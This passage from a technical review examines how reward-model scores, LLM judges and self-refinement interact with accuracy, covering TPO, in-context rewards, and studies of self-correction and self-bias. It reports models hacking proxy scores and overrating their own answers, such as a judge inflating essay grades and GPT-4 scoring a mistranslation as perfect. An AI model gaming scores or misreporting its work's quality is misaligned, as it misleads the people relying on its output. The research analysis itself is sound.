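In one synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues used 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and made the proxy misleading only for the top few per cent. With the top 5% affected, the tuned soft method achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50. Another test used a gold reward model and smaller proxies, as Gao and colleagues had done. When the gold score rose and then fell under best-of-N, a suitable λ kept it close to its peak. In some runs, selecting by the proxy lowered the gold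 score from the start, and ignoring the proxy worked best.

*From Curiosity to Caution* proposes a different remedy, pessimistic selection, which lowers an answer's score when the reward estimate is uncertain. This can keep an unusual answer from being chosen because of an unreliable high score.

Neither of Khalaf and colleagues' tests used answers checked for correctness, but an answer key or test suite could supply the true rewards for HedgeTune. A single λ or N for a set of problems would still be a compromise, because the point at which wrong answers start to get the highest scores differs from problem to problem.

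## Regenerating answers with reward scores in the context

Best-of-N only chooses among independent samples, whereas in-context regeneration can produce answers that independent sampling rarely would. Reward scores can determine which earlier answers go into the prompt, appear there as numbers, and be used to select the final answer from all those generated.

### How Test-Time Preference Optimization works

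Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, describe a method called TPO that uses scores to choose which answers to show and which one to return. It handles each prompt separately:

1. The language model writes N answers, and a reward model scores them.
2. The language model receives the highest-scored answer, labelled "chosen", and the lowest-scored, labelled "rejected". It explains in words why one was chosen and the other rejected.
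3. It turns the explanation into suggestions for improving the chosen answer.
4. It writes N new answers that follow the suggestions. The reward model scores them, and they join the pool.
5. After D rounds of steps 2 to 4, TPO returns the highest-scored answer in the whole pool.

With N = 5 and two rounds, the pool contains 15 answers. With N = 20 and five rounds, it contains 120.

The language model receives only the labels, not the scores. The reward model gives no reasons, so the language model's explanation in step 2 is a guess. In one example, a user asks how to get water in the desert. The chosen answer describes five methods, and the rejected one is a single sentence naming two. The language model praised the chosen answer for its detail and suggested adding examples, limitations, tips and references.

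The rewritten answer was longer and made new factual claims, including that Petra was built around a natural oasis. In another example, the rewrite added prices to a list of animation software. TPO has no step that checks such additions.

### Scores and accuracy under TPO

Li and colleagues tested TPO on Llama-3.1-70B-SFT, which learned from example answers but had no preference training, and on two models with preference training. They chose answers with the reward model FsfairX, except in one run that used a reward model from the Tulu 3 project.

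The table shows the mean FsfairX score on 500 prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless conversation, and accuracy on the 500 problems in MATH-500.

| Model and method | Answers per prompt | HH-RLHF score | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-SFT | 1 | −4.1 | 61.8% |
| + TPO, two rounds, N = 5 | 15 | −0.6 | 71.2% |
| + TPO, five rounds, N = 20 | 120 | 0.4 | 71.8% |
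| + TPO, two rounds, N = 5, Tulu reward model | 15 | 0.1 | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 1 | −0.5 | 66.4% |
| + TPO, two rounds, N = 5 | 15 | 1.3 | 71.6% |
| Mistral-Small-Instruct (22B) | 1 | −0.4 | 57.6% |
| + TPO, two rounds, N = 5 | 15 | 1.1 | 62.2% |

Two rounds of TPO raised the SFT model's reward score by 3.5 and its accuracy by 9.4 points, or 47 problems. If the two runs are treated as independent, the standard error of the accuracy difference is about 3 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The other two models solved 26 and 23 more problems. These gains are less certain by the same calculation, but accuracy rose for all three models.

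The larger search raised the SFT model's score by another 1.0 but added only three right answers. Even if only three problems' results changed, all three would change in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time.

Across the Llama runs, the HH-RLHF score predicted maths accuracy poorly. With TPO, accuracy was always between 70.0% and 71.8%, while the score ranged from −0.6 to 1.3. The SFT model with two rounds of TPO solved 24 more problems than the Instruct model without TPO, although their scores were almost the same.

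Choosing answers with the Tulu reward model raised the FsfairX score to 0.1, further than choosing with FsfairX itself did in the same number of rounds. So the higher scores do not depend only on errors peculiar to FsfairX, though the two reward models may share biases, such as a preference for detailed answers.

A more basic difficulty is that the two columns of results come from different prompts. TPO can raise both scores on conversations and accuracy on maths problems without the two gains having much to do with each other. The table does not show whether the maths answers whose scores rose most were the ones that became correct.

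### Separating selection from rewriting

TPO's results also combine the effects of selecting among outputs and revising text. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) treats these as separate routes to reward hacking. TPO's pool of outputs only grows, so the top score for a prompt can never fall as rounds are added, even if every rewrite is worse than the original.

A rough calculation suggests that selection alone could account for the observed rise of 1.0. If scores for answers to the same prompt are normally distributed, the highest of 15 independent answers is on average 1.74 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 120 is about 2.57 above it. The larger search would therefore gain 0.83 standard deviations even if rewriting did nothing, which comes to 1.0 if the standard deviation is 1.2. Scores varied much more than that in Li and colleagues' illustration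 of the method, where four answers to one question scored −6.5, −5.2, −3.5 and −0.3.

Selection could explain much of the accuracy gain too. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, two ordinary reward models raised MATH500 accuracy by seven or eight points just by choosing among 32 answers. Those experiments used a different language model and different reward models, so the comparison is only suggestive. A better control would have FsfairX choose among 15 independent answers from the SFT model on the same problems.

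Li and colleagues compared TPO with best-of-N on prompts from three chat datasets, with GPT-4 as the judge. TPO with 15 answers won 65.2% of comparisons against best-of-30 and 57.5% against best-of-60. This suggests that rewriting improves chat answers as rated by an LLM judge, but the comparison did not measure correctness on maths problems.

There is also direct evidence that rewriting raises scores. Li and colleagues plotted the average score of each round's new answers before the final selection. This average rose for the three models in the table, most in the first round.

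They also tested a simpler revision method, which has the model rewrite the best answer so far without seeing a rejected one. It raised the SFT model's scores, but by less than TPO did from the second round on, and it helped the two preference-trained models little. Seeing a rejected answer beside a good one seems to help. The revision method still uses the reward model to choose the best answer, so it does not test rewriting without scores.

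With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average score of the new answers fell from round to round. Li and colleagues say this is because the model follows written instructions less well. Since TPO keeps the original answers in the pool, it could still return one of them.

### TPO with test results as the score

In *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran TPO on the same 8-billion-parameter model with other sources of reward. For short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark, they scored answers by the share of tests passed, which confident wording or added detail cannot raise.

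After four rounds, 48% of TPO's programs passed all their tests, and the later rounds added little. Wang and colleagues' own method reached 61%. It stores partial successes, such as a change that fixes one failing test, and prompts the model to build on them. The gap shows that an accurate score does not ensure accurate answers, because the language model must also be able to turn the feedback into a working program.

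Their translation experiments used a learned reward model to select outputs and a separate automatic quality measure to evaluate them. The table gives scores on the quality measure for translations from Chinese, where higher is better.

| Method | English | Russian | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.4 | 86.3 | 89.0 |
| Best-of-60 | 91.0 | 84.9 | 82.7 |
| TPO, four rounds | 88.8 | 92.6 | 87.7 |

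Choosing the highest-scored of 60 translations improved the English results but worsened the Russian and German ones. TPO did better than best-of-60 in Russian and German, though its German translations were still slightly worse than the original model's. Under TPO, the share of German sentences that could not be matched between source and translation also rose from 4.4% to 6.8%. Failed matches often indicate omitted or added text. The quality measure is itself a trained model, so these results show disagreement between two learned scorers rather than a count of errors.

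### Scoring and checking the same maths answers

*Textual Self-Attention Network* (Mo, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) reports both a reward-model score and exact accuracy on MATH-500. Its method, TSAN, is similar to TPO but shows the language model the four highest-scored answers. The model compares them, combines their strengths in a new answer, criticises the result and writes further versions. TSAN then returns the highest-scored answer from all rounds.

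The table shows the results for a compressed version of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with FsfairX as the reward model.

| Method | Mean score on MATH-500 | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −8.34 | 24.0% |
| TSAN, three rounds | −3.35 | 38.0% |
| TSAN, five rounds | −3.03 | 38.0% |

In the first three rounds, score and accuracy rose together. In the next two, the score rose by 0.32 but accuracy stayed the same. This matches the pattern in Li and colleagues' results, but here score and accuracy were measured on the same problems.

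Additional right answers can explain only a small part of the first gain, according to the formula for splitting a rise in the mean score. The score rose by 4.99 points, and the share of right answers rose by 0.14. For accuracy to explain the whole rise, right answers would have had to score about 36 points (4.99/0.14) above wrong ones at the start. If the gap was 5 points, similar to Skywork-Llama-8B's on grade-school maths, the additional right answers account for 0.70 points of the rise, or 14%. The rest comes from score changes within the groups of right and wrong answers. An analyst who saw only the score would therefore greatly overestimate how many more problems the model had solved.

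The low starting accuracy is a reason for caution. Li and colleagues measured 66.4% for the uncompressed version of this model, and compression to about four bits per weight normally lowers accuracy by far less than 42 points. Some of the original answers may have been cut off or written in a format that the checker could not read. Such answers would be marked wrong and would probably get low reward scores too, so repairing them would raise both accuracy and reward scores without any improvement in mathematical ability.

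Mo and colleagues also tested newer models. For these, the scores are from HH-RLHF, so the two measures again describe different prompts.

| Model and method | HH-RLHF score | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | 1.63 | 96.0% |
| + TPO | 1.44 | 95.0% |
| + TSAN | 1.68 | 97.6% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 2.52 | 96.4% |
| + TSAN | 2.57 | 96.4% |
| Qwen-3-Plus | 2.47 | 90.0% |
| + TSAN | 1.96 | 90.8% |

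Most of these changes in accuracy are too small to interpret. Models that solve 96% of the problems have only 20 left to solve, and a change of one percentage point is five problems.

The two falls in score are puzzling because TPO and TSAN both return the highest-scored answer from a pool that includes the model's first attempts. On average, that answer should score at least as high as a single attempt. The fall of 0.51 for Qwen-3-Plus suggests that the original model ran with different settings, or that the scored answer was not always the top one in the pool. This row should therefore not be taken as evidence that accuracy rose because the method did not follow the reward model's scores.

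### Showing the model its earlier scores

After each attempt, in-context reinforcement learning adds the answer and its numerical reward to the language model's prompt, and the model tries again. The name reflects the hypothesis that the model learns from the rewards in its prompt, as a reinforcement learning algorithm does by updating weights.

*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 wrote the solutions and, under a separate prompt, scored each step by whether 24 was still reachable: 3 for "sure", 1 for "likely" and 0 for "impossible". A program then checked the final expression exactly, but GPT-4.1 was not given the result.

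The most successful version alternated between instructions to write a completely different solution and instructions to write one that would earn a higher reward. With 50 attempts, it solved 90% of 100 problems. When the model chose which instruction to follow, it solved 84%. Best-of-N solved 49%, and two methods based on written self-criticism, Self-Refine and Reflexion, solved 47% and 44%.

These figures count a problem as solved if any of the first 50 attempts was correct. Regeneration found right answers that independent sampling missed. A user without a checker would also need GPT-4.1's own scores to pick out the right answer from the 50, and the figures do not measure how often they would have done so. The success rate of individual attempts rose and fell as the instructions alternated.

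The scores in this experiment can show which step of an attempt went wrong. One attempt to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13 began with 9 + 10 = 19 and 19 − 13 = 6, and each step received a 3. The next step, 6 + 4 = 10, received a 0. Multiplying 6 by 4 instead would have given 24.

The method also raised accuracy on harder maths, but with little or no advantage over Self-Refine. On the AIME competition, Qwen3-32B without extended reasoning solved 22.5% of the problems by itself, 43.3% with Self-Refine (13 of 30 problems) and 46.7% with in-context rewards (14 of 30). With extended reasoning, Self-Refine scored 83.3% and in-context rewards 80.0%.

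Song and colleagues present two tests as evidence that the model uses the rewards, but neither removes the scores while keeping everything else the same. In the first, they set every reward to zero, and performance fell. But a zero in the Game of 24 means that a step cannot lead to 24, so this change replaces useful information with false information. In the second, they removed the rewards and always asked for a different solution. Performance was also worse, but this test changed the instructions as well as the rewards.

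They also examined attention heads, the parts of the network that determine how much weight it gives to each earlier token. In Qwen3-32B, 29% of the heads they examined gave significantly more or less attention to high-reward answers, compared with the 5% expected by chance. However, high-reward and low-reward answers also differ in wording, and a head could be responding to the wording instead of the reward score.

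### Replacing the scores

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, separated the scores from the answers by changing only the scores. They used Python tasks from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, where the reward was the share of tests passed, and ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments with its own scoring rules. The prompt for each new attempt contained earlier attempts at the same task with one of four kinds of reward:

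- the true reward
- a flipped reward, which gives the best attempts the lowest numbers
- a random reward
- no reward at all

A fifth condition sampled new answers without earlier attempts in the prompt. Kwon and colleagues ran 50 rounds of coding and 10 of ScienceWorld with Qwen-3.5-9B.

All four conditions with earlier attempts did better than independent sampling, and random or missing rewards helped about as much as true ones. On the coding tasks, flipped rewards did slightly worse than true rewards but still clearly better than no earlier attempts. If the improvement had come mainly from learning which attempts to copy and which to avoid, flipping the rewards should have reversed it.

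The experiment cannot rule out a modest effect. On HumanEval+, the model scored 3.7 percentage points higher with true rewards than with missing rewards in the final round (95% confidence interval −5.6 to 13.0). All six intervals that Kwon and colleagues report for comparisons with random and missing rewards include zero, but some also include differences large enough to matter in practice.

A second test held the earlier attempts fixed so that the conditions could not diverge over time. Six models tried 30 problems from each coding benchmark, giving 360 combinations of model and problem. In 213 of them, attempts with true rewards did not improve on independent sampling. In another 133, they did improve on it, but random or flipped rewards worked at least as well. True rewards beat independent sampling, random rewards and flipped rewards in only 14.

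The figure of 14 probably understates how often rewards matter. If the rewards had no effect and ties never occurred, true rewards would come first among the three conditions at least a third of the time by chance, or in about 49 of the 147 cases with an improvement. The much lower count suggests that many cases were ties, perhaps because every condition solved the problem. Kwon and colleagues' definition counts a tie as evidence that the reward did not matter, but the problem may just have been too easy to show a difference.

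### What the earlier attempts contribute

Kwon and colleagues then measured how much more likely the model was to write a particular attempt when the prompt included it than when it didn't. Showing the lowest-scored attempt raised its average log-probability per token by 0.416, making each token about 1.5 times as likely on average. Changing the rewards shifted this figure by at most 0.058, or 14% of the effect of showing the attempt.

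The shifts were in the direction that reinforcement learning would predict, so the rewards do affect the model's output, but much less than the text does. In a sample of 500 new programs per condition, the share that matched any of the ten earlier attempts was 16% with none of those attempts in the context, 34% with the attempts but no rewards, and 31% with the attempts and their true rewards. Labelling every attempt a failure reduced the share only to about 27%, and an instruction to try something different left it at about 30%.

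For good attempts, the reward matters more than we would expect from the 14% figure. The model reproduced the highest-scored attempt 1.1% of the time without seeing it, 1.8% after seeing it without a reward, and 3.0% after seeing it with its true reward. Adding the reward had a larger effect than showing the attempt alone, although both effects are small. Moving that attempt to the end of the prompt raised the rate to 13.2%.

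Earlier attempts were useful even when they did not work. On MBPP+, new programs had an average reward of 0.245 when the prompt contained earlier attempts, 0.243 when the lines of those attempts were shuffled and 0.242 when a random token broke their syntax. Attempts at a different task gave only 0.122. These results show that the model gains little from an attempt being correct as written. Kwon and colleagues go further and conclude that the model relies on the attempts' surface form and not on their meaning. That may be too strong, since a program with its lines out of order still contains the function names, formulas and edge cases of the original.

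Kwon and colleagues' rewards came from exact tests or a simulator, so they were about as reliable as scores can be, yet the model improved nearly as much without the rewards. When accuracy rises after a developer adds scored attempts to the prompt, the attempts are therefore a more likely cause than the scores. If the score also rises, that does not show that the model was optimizing for it.

It also suggests that a reward model's errors do the most damage when they determine which answers go into the language model's prompt or which one the user receives. A wrong score shown beside an answer may have little effect on what the language model writes next. Kwon and colleagues found that filling the prompt with the highest-scored attempts worked better than filling it with the lowest-scored ones, so scores can help through selection even when including them in the prompt has little effect.

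These findings may not apply to larger models or to more detailed rewards. Kwon and colleagues tested small and mid-sized models and gave each attempt one score, whereas Song and colleagues used GPT-4.1 in the Game of 24 and scored every step. A score that identifies the faulty step gives the model more information than one score for the whole attempt.

The form of the feedback matters too. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers in ScienceWorld with words such as "failure" and "partial success", flipping the labels did lower performance. TPO's labels are also words, and the language model must explain them before it writes again, so they may have more influence than a bare score. Randomly swapping "chosen" and "rejected" while keeping the same two answers in the prompt would test this.

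## Regenerating answers under the model's own criticism

Test-Time Preference Optimization uses a separate reward model to rank answers. In self-refinement, a language model instead grades its own answer, criticises it and rewrites it. The grade can then rise either because the answer improved or because the grading became more lenient.

### Essays rewritten for a judge

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, compared a language model's grades with human ones. They started with 23 personal essays people had written for college applications. A language model judge used a rubric covering grammar, depth, detail and style to grade each essay from 1 to 10, and suggested improvements. The same model, under a different system prompt, then rewrote the essay. This continued for five rounds.

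The judge and the author could each see either one or three earlier rounds. The four combinations produced 92 sequences of essays for GPT-3.5 and another 92 for GPT-4.

The researchers also recruited 23 people with a background in the humanities. Three of them graded each essay with the same rubric, and nobody saw two essays from the same sequence. An "offline" copy of the judge also graded the essays, without seeing earlier versions or feedback.

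With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human ones. Both judges used the same model and rubric, so the model's general preferences about essays cannot explain the gap. Grammar was the only part of the rubric on which human scores kept rising along with the judge's.

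In one sequence, small edits raised the depth score from 7 to 9. The judge had suggested that a student who had led a choral speaking team should explore how this had shaped their leadership style. The author slightly reworded the first paragraph and added two sentences at the end, including a claim that the experience "has since influenced my leadership style". In the next round the author returned the same text, but the judge lowered depth to 8 and detail from 9 to 7, so individual grades were also noisy.

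The gap between judge and human scores was clear when the judge and the author saw the same number of earlier rounds, and larger with three rounds than with one. When one role saw more rounds than the other, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared context leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. But each combination had only 23 sequences, so the study could have missed a real gap when the roles saw different numbers of rounds.

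GPT-4 showed a smaller gap. Its judge still gave higher scores than people did, but the human scores also rose in the later rounds.

The judge in this experiment is a prompted language model, not a trained reward model, and essay quality has no answer key. The results therefore show a score moving away from human opinion, but they can't show whether it moved away from verifiable accuracy.

### Measuring how much a model overrates its own answers

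Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, studied self-bias, a model's tendency to overrate its own output, on tasks that included some with exact checks. They define it as

bias = average of (model's score for its own answer − true score)

Overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in this average, so they also measure how lopsided the differences are. If x_i is the difference for answer i, then

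distance skewness = 1 − (sum of |x_i − x_j|) / (sum of |x_i + x_j|)

with both sums taken over all pairs. Differences of −3 and 3 give a skewness of 0, while differences of 3 and 3 give 1.

The models refined their answers for up to ten rounds and kept a new version only if they gave it a higher score than the old one. Because of the regressional effect described earlier, this rule can increase bias even if a model has no preference for its own writing.

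In the translation task, each minor error cost one point and each major error five, with a minimum score of −25. A graduate student graded 50 of each model's translations from Yoruba to English before refinement and after ten rounds. GPT-4's bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. The translations did not measurably improve by the student's grades, though they became more fluent by an automatic measure.

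One sentence to be translated was about mice that used to be diabetic and no longer were. GPT-4 reversed the meaning and wrote that rats without diabetes had developed it. After two rewrites the mistake remained and the human score was still −11, but GPT-4's own score had risen from −11 to 0, which means a perfect translation.

Xu and colleagues then replaced GPT-4's criticism with feedback from a program that had access to a reference translation. The program gave the location, type and severity of each error but not the correction. After two rewrites, GPT-4's translation had the right meaning, and its human score was −1. GPT-4 could therefore correct the sentence when given the locations of the errors.

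Another task was to write a text that used about 30 given words, and a program can check exactly whether the text uses them all. GPT-3.5 used all the words in about 2% of its first texts and about 20% of its fifth-round texts. Refinement helped here, but the model's estimate of its success rose much faster than its actual success.

On 100 problems from MATH, right answers had a true score of 1 and wrong answers 0, and the model scored its own answers on the same scale. Bias is therefore the share of answers the model approves minus the share that are right. If it approves 80 answers and 60 are right, the bias is 0.20. Bias grew over the rounds for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini, so approval became a worse estimate of accuracy.

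*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that an LLM judge without a reference answer measures how plausible an answer is, not whether it is correct. When the judge had to commit to its own answer first, its false-positive rate fell from 72% to 1%. A full assessment of this stricter judge would also need to measure what share of correct answers it rejects.

### Self-correction without the right answer

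Several early studies reported that self-criticism made language models much better at reasoning. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that some of these studies had used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising. They repeated the procedure with and without the correct answer on GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

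| Model and method | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, first answer | 75.9 | 75.8 | 26.0 |
| Revising only wrong answers | 84.3 | 89.7 | 29.0 |
| Revising without the key, one round | 75.1 | 38.1 | 25.0 |
| Revising without the key, two rounds | 74.7 | 41.8 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, first answer | 95.5 | 82.0 | 49.0 |
| Revising only wrong answers | 97.5 | 85.5 | 59.0 |
| Revising without the key, one round | 91.5 | 79.5 | 49.0 |
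| Revising without the key, two rounds | 89.0 | 80.0 | 43.0 |

If revision stops as soon as an answer matches the answer key, a right answer can't be replaced by a wrong one, so even random guessing raises accuracy. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so after a wrong answer, trying two of the other four at random will find the right one half the time. This would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached by criticising its answers.

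Without the answer key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell by about half. Huang and colleagues attribute this to wrong options that seem relevant, combined with a prompt that pushes the model to change its answer. On GSM8K, Llama 2's accuracy fell after one round from 62.0% to 43.5% when the prompt asked for any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when it asked the model to verify the answer and explain. None of the three prompts tested on Llama 2 and GPT-4 Turbo raised accuracy on either benchmark.

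Whether self-correction appears to help also depends on the instructions for the first answer. In an earlier study, it appeared to help models write texts using a given list of words, but the first prompt did not clearly say that every word was required. When Huang and colleagues added this instruction, the first texts included 81.8% of the words, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1%.

A fair comparison must also account for the number of responses each method generates. The researchers tested a method in which several copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers. With nine responses per problem, it reached 83.0% accuracy on GSM8K, while taking the most common of nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

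### Changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong

Revision changes accuracy only when it turns a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. With both changes measured as shares of all questions,

accuracy after = accuracy before + (wrong to right) − (right to wrong)

*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) uses these two rates to define the net benefit of correction. The number of answers a model revises is a poor measure of that benefit. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) found that some methods revise often but still have lower final accuracy.

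The table shows both kinds of change for several models, in percentage points. The MATH results come from *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), and the others from *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026). The SAT (Boolean satisfiability) problems ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE contains expert-level questions.

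| Model and test | Before | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, MATH | 52.6 | 4.6 | 15.8 | 41.4 |
| Same model after training to self-correct, MATH | 60.0 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 64.4 |
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6 | 32.5 | 2.1 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 78.6 | 14.5 | 0.4 | 92.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0 | 12.8 | 13.3 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 85.1 |
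| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, HLE multiple choice | 16.5 | 15.5 | 8.5 | 23.5 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.8% of its answers on BBEH, almost as large a share as DeepSeek V3.1 corrected on SAT. Its accuracy still fell, because it also changed 13.3% of its answers from right to wrong.

A model that starts with high accuracy has few errors to correct and many right answers to lose. If a is the initial accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the model fixes and l the share of right answers that it loses, then

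change in accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × l

At 50% accuracy, revision helps if f, the share of wrong answers it corrects, is greater than l, the share of right answers it makes wrong. At 90%, f must be more than nine times l. Results from *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of reasoning in materials science, fit this pattern. Self-correction lowered the accuracy of five models by 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones. Overall, it improved 233 answers and made 342 worse. In about 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had criticised a mistake that did not exist.

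### Learning when to leave an answer alone

Kumar and colleagues first tried to teach Gemini 1.5 Flash to correct itself by training it on its own successful corrections. The trained model turned even more right answers wrong, 19.6% of the total. All the training examples began with a wrong answer, so none showed it keeping a right answer. Adding such examples reduced the figure to 2.2%, but the model also fixed fewer wrong answers, and revision raised accuracy by only 0.4 points.

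They then used reinforcement learning, with a program checking both the first and the second answer. The second answer earned a bonus of

α × (second answer correct − first answer correct)

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and α is a positive number. Turning a wrong answer right therefore gained α, and turning a right answer wrong lost it. In ordinary reinforcement learning without this bonus, the model had learned to write a better first answer and then hardly change it. An initial training stage also improved the second answers while keeping the first ones close to those of the original model.

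As the table shows, this training only slightly raised the share of answers that went from wrong to right, from 4.6% to 5.8%. Most of the improvement came from far fewer answers going from right to wrong. The training used checked answers, but the finished model corrected itself without them.

### Where newer models correct themselves

Some recent models can improve their answers by revising them, without special training or outside help. Stav and colleagues tested five models, counting two versions of Gemini Pro as one, and all five did better on Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems after revision. Checking a proposed solution to a SAT problem is much easier than finding one, since the model can go through the conditions one by one. Across 23 types of task in BBEH, revision tended to help more on tasks whose answers two LLM judges rated easier to check (rank correlation 0.65).

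The revision prompt for SAT included an instruction to check every condition in turn, which the first prompt lacked. Part of the gain may therefore come from better instructions, the problem Huang and colleagues had identified earlier. Stav and colleagues also did not compare revision with using the same computation to generate several independent answers.

A model can also revise its answer while it is still reasoning. *AhaPro* (2026) compares the first answer a model favours while reasoning about Chinese picture puzzles with its final answer. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 23 of 101 wrong first answers and changed 6 of 101 right ones to wrong, a net gain of 8.4 percentage points. Gemini 3.5 Flash gained almost nothing.

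*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested self-refinement in 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including maths, law and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten requirements, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it meets all of them. The table shows the percentage of answers that passed.

| Model | First answer | After four rounds of self-refinement | After four rounds with feedback |
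|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |

In the last column, the feedback told the model which requirements its previous answer had failed to meet. Without that feedback, reasoning models usually did slightly better than ordinary ones, but no model gained more than 2.6 points. Results varied by subject, with Claude Opus 4.1 gaining 7.8 points on law questions. In a separate test on the AIME 2024 maths competition, Claude Sonnet 4 gained about 13 points, or four of 30 problems.

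DeepSeek-R1 used about 70% fewer reasoning tokens after its first answer. In an example from Lee and colleagues, it tried several approaches to a probability problem on the first attempt, but by the third it mostly confirmed that its previous answer was consistent.

Identifying what to fix seems to be a major obstacle. When the researchers showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the full checklist without marking the failed items, it passed 75.8% of the problems after the same number of rounds. Part of this gain may come from hints in the checklists, because the researchers wrote most of them using reference answers.

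### Feedback from someone who knows the answer

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave models accurate feedback without revealing the final answer. When a model got a question wrong, GPT-4.1 mini compared its answer with the correct one and, where available, a full solution. GPT-4.1 mini then explained the mistake, and a filter removed the final answer from the explanation. The model being tested could try up to ten times. As in the earlier studies that used an answer key, models revised only wrong answers, so accuracy could not fall.

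Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below the researchers' estimate of what a model could achieve by using all the good feedback. On AIME 2024, even the best models stayed 15 to 25 points below that estimate. On most of the problems Claude 3.7 still got wrong at the end, the feedback was clear and correct but the model failed to use it.

Models improved more when they were given detailed explanations than when they were told only that an answer was wrong. Llama 4 Maverick reached 96.5% on GPQA with explanations and about 86% without them. Each GPQA question has four options, so a model that tried a different one each time would have solved every question within four attempts. Jiang and colleagues found that models often repeated the same one or two wrong options.

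The researchers then had two Llama 4 models sample 25 answers in each round and discard any they had already tried. This raised accuracy but did not close the gap. A model's confidence in its first answer did not predict whether it would eventually correct that answer.

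## System prompts and the scores they produce

A new system prompt can change reward-model scores in two ways. It may lead the language model to write a different answer, which then gets a different score and may also differ in accuracy. If the reward model also receives the system prompt as input, even an identical answer can get a different score, although its accuracy is unchanged.

Scoring both sets of answers under both prompts separates the two effects. Suppose the mean scores are:

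| | Old prompt in the reward model's input | New prompt in the reward model's input |
|---|---|---|
| Answers written under the old prompt | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Answers written under the new prompt | 1.2 | 1.9 |

A developer who changes both the answers and the system prompt in the reward model's input sees the score rise by 0.9. With the old prompt in the input, the new answers score only 0.2 higher than the old ones, and the other 0.7 comes from changing the prompt. With the new prompt in the input, the new answers score 0.3 higher, so the split depends slightly on which prompt the comparison uses.

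A reward model's input should sometimes include the system prompt. If the system prompt tells the language model to answer English questions in French, a reward model without that instruction in its input may give low scores to answers that correctly follow it.

### The same answer with different input

Changing the prompt can move a fixed answer's score by a standard deviation or more, as Poolwise found. It can also change the gaps between different answers' scores.

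Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tested ten reward models with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma. One 2-billion-parameter model gave "LOVE" 4.56, "love" 4.34 or 4.31 depending on whether a space came before it, and "Hitler" −9.5.

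The reward models' scores were more sensitive to differences between positive words than between negative ones. This pattern reversed when the researchers used a negative question. They compare it to framing effects in people, whose judgements can depend on whether the same choice is described positively or negatively.

Part of the reversal is appropriate, because a negative word can be a good answer to a negative question. The experiment changed the user's question rather than a system prompt, and it had no answer key for its one-word answers. It still shows that a prompt can affect how strongly a reward model separates two answers. Correcting for the prompt's average score would not remove this effect.

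In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) scored the same answers with and without a user's reaction in the reward model's input. They used real chats from LMSYS-chat-1M in which the user seemed unhappy with an answer. A typical reaction might be a request to label an axis on a plot. A stronger language model then wrote one new answer from the original question alone and another using the old answer and the user's reaction.

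The table shows how often the reward model scored the first answer above the second.

| First answer | Second answer | Without the reaction | With the reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model, question only | Original answer | 86% | 81% |
| Stronger model, using the reaction | Original answer | 61% | 89% |
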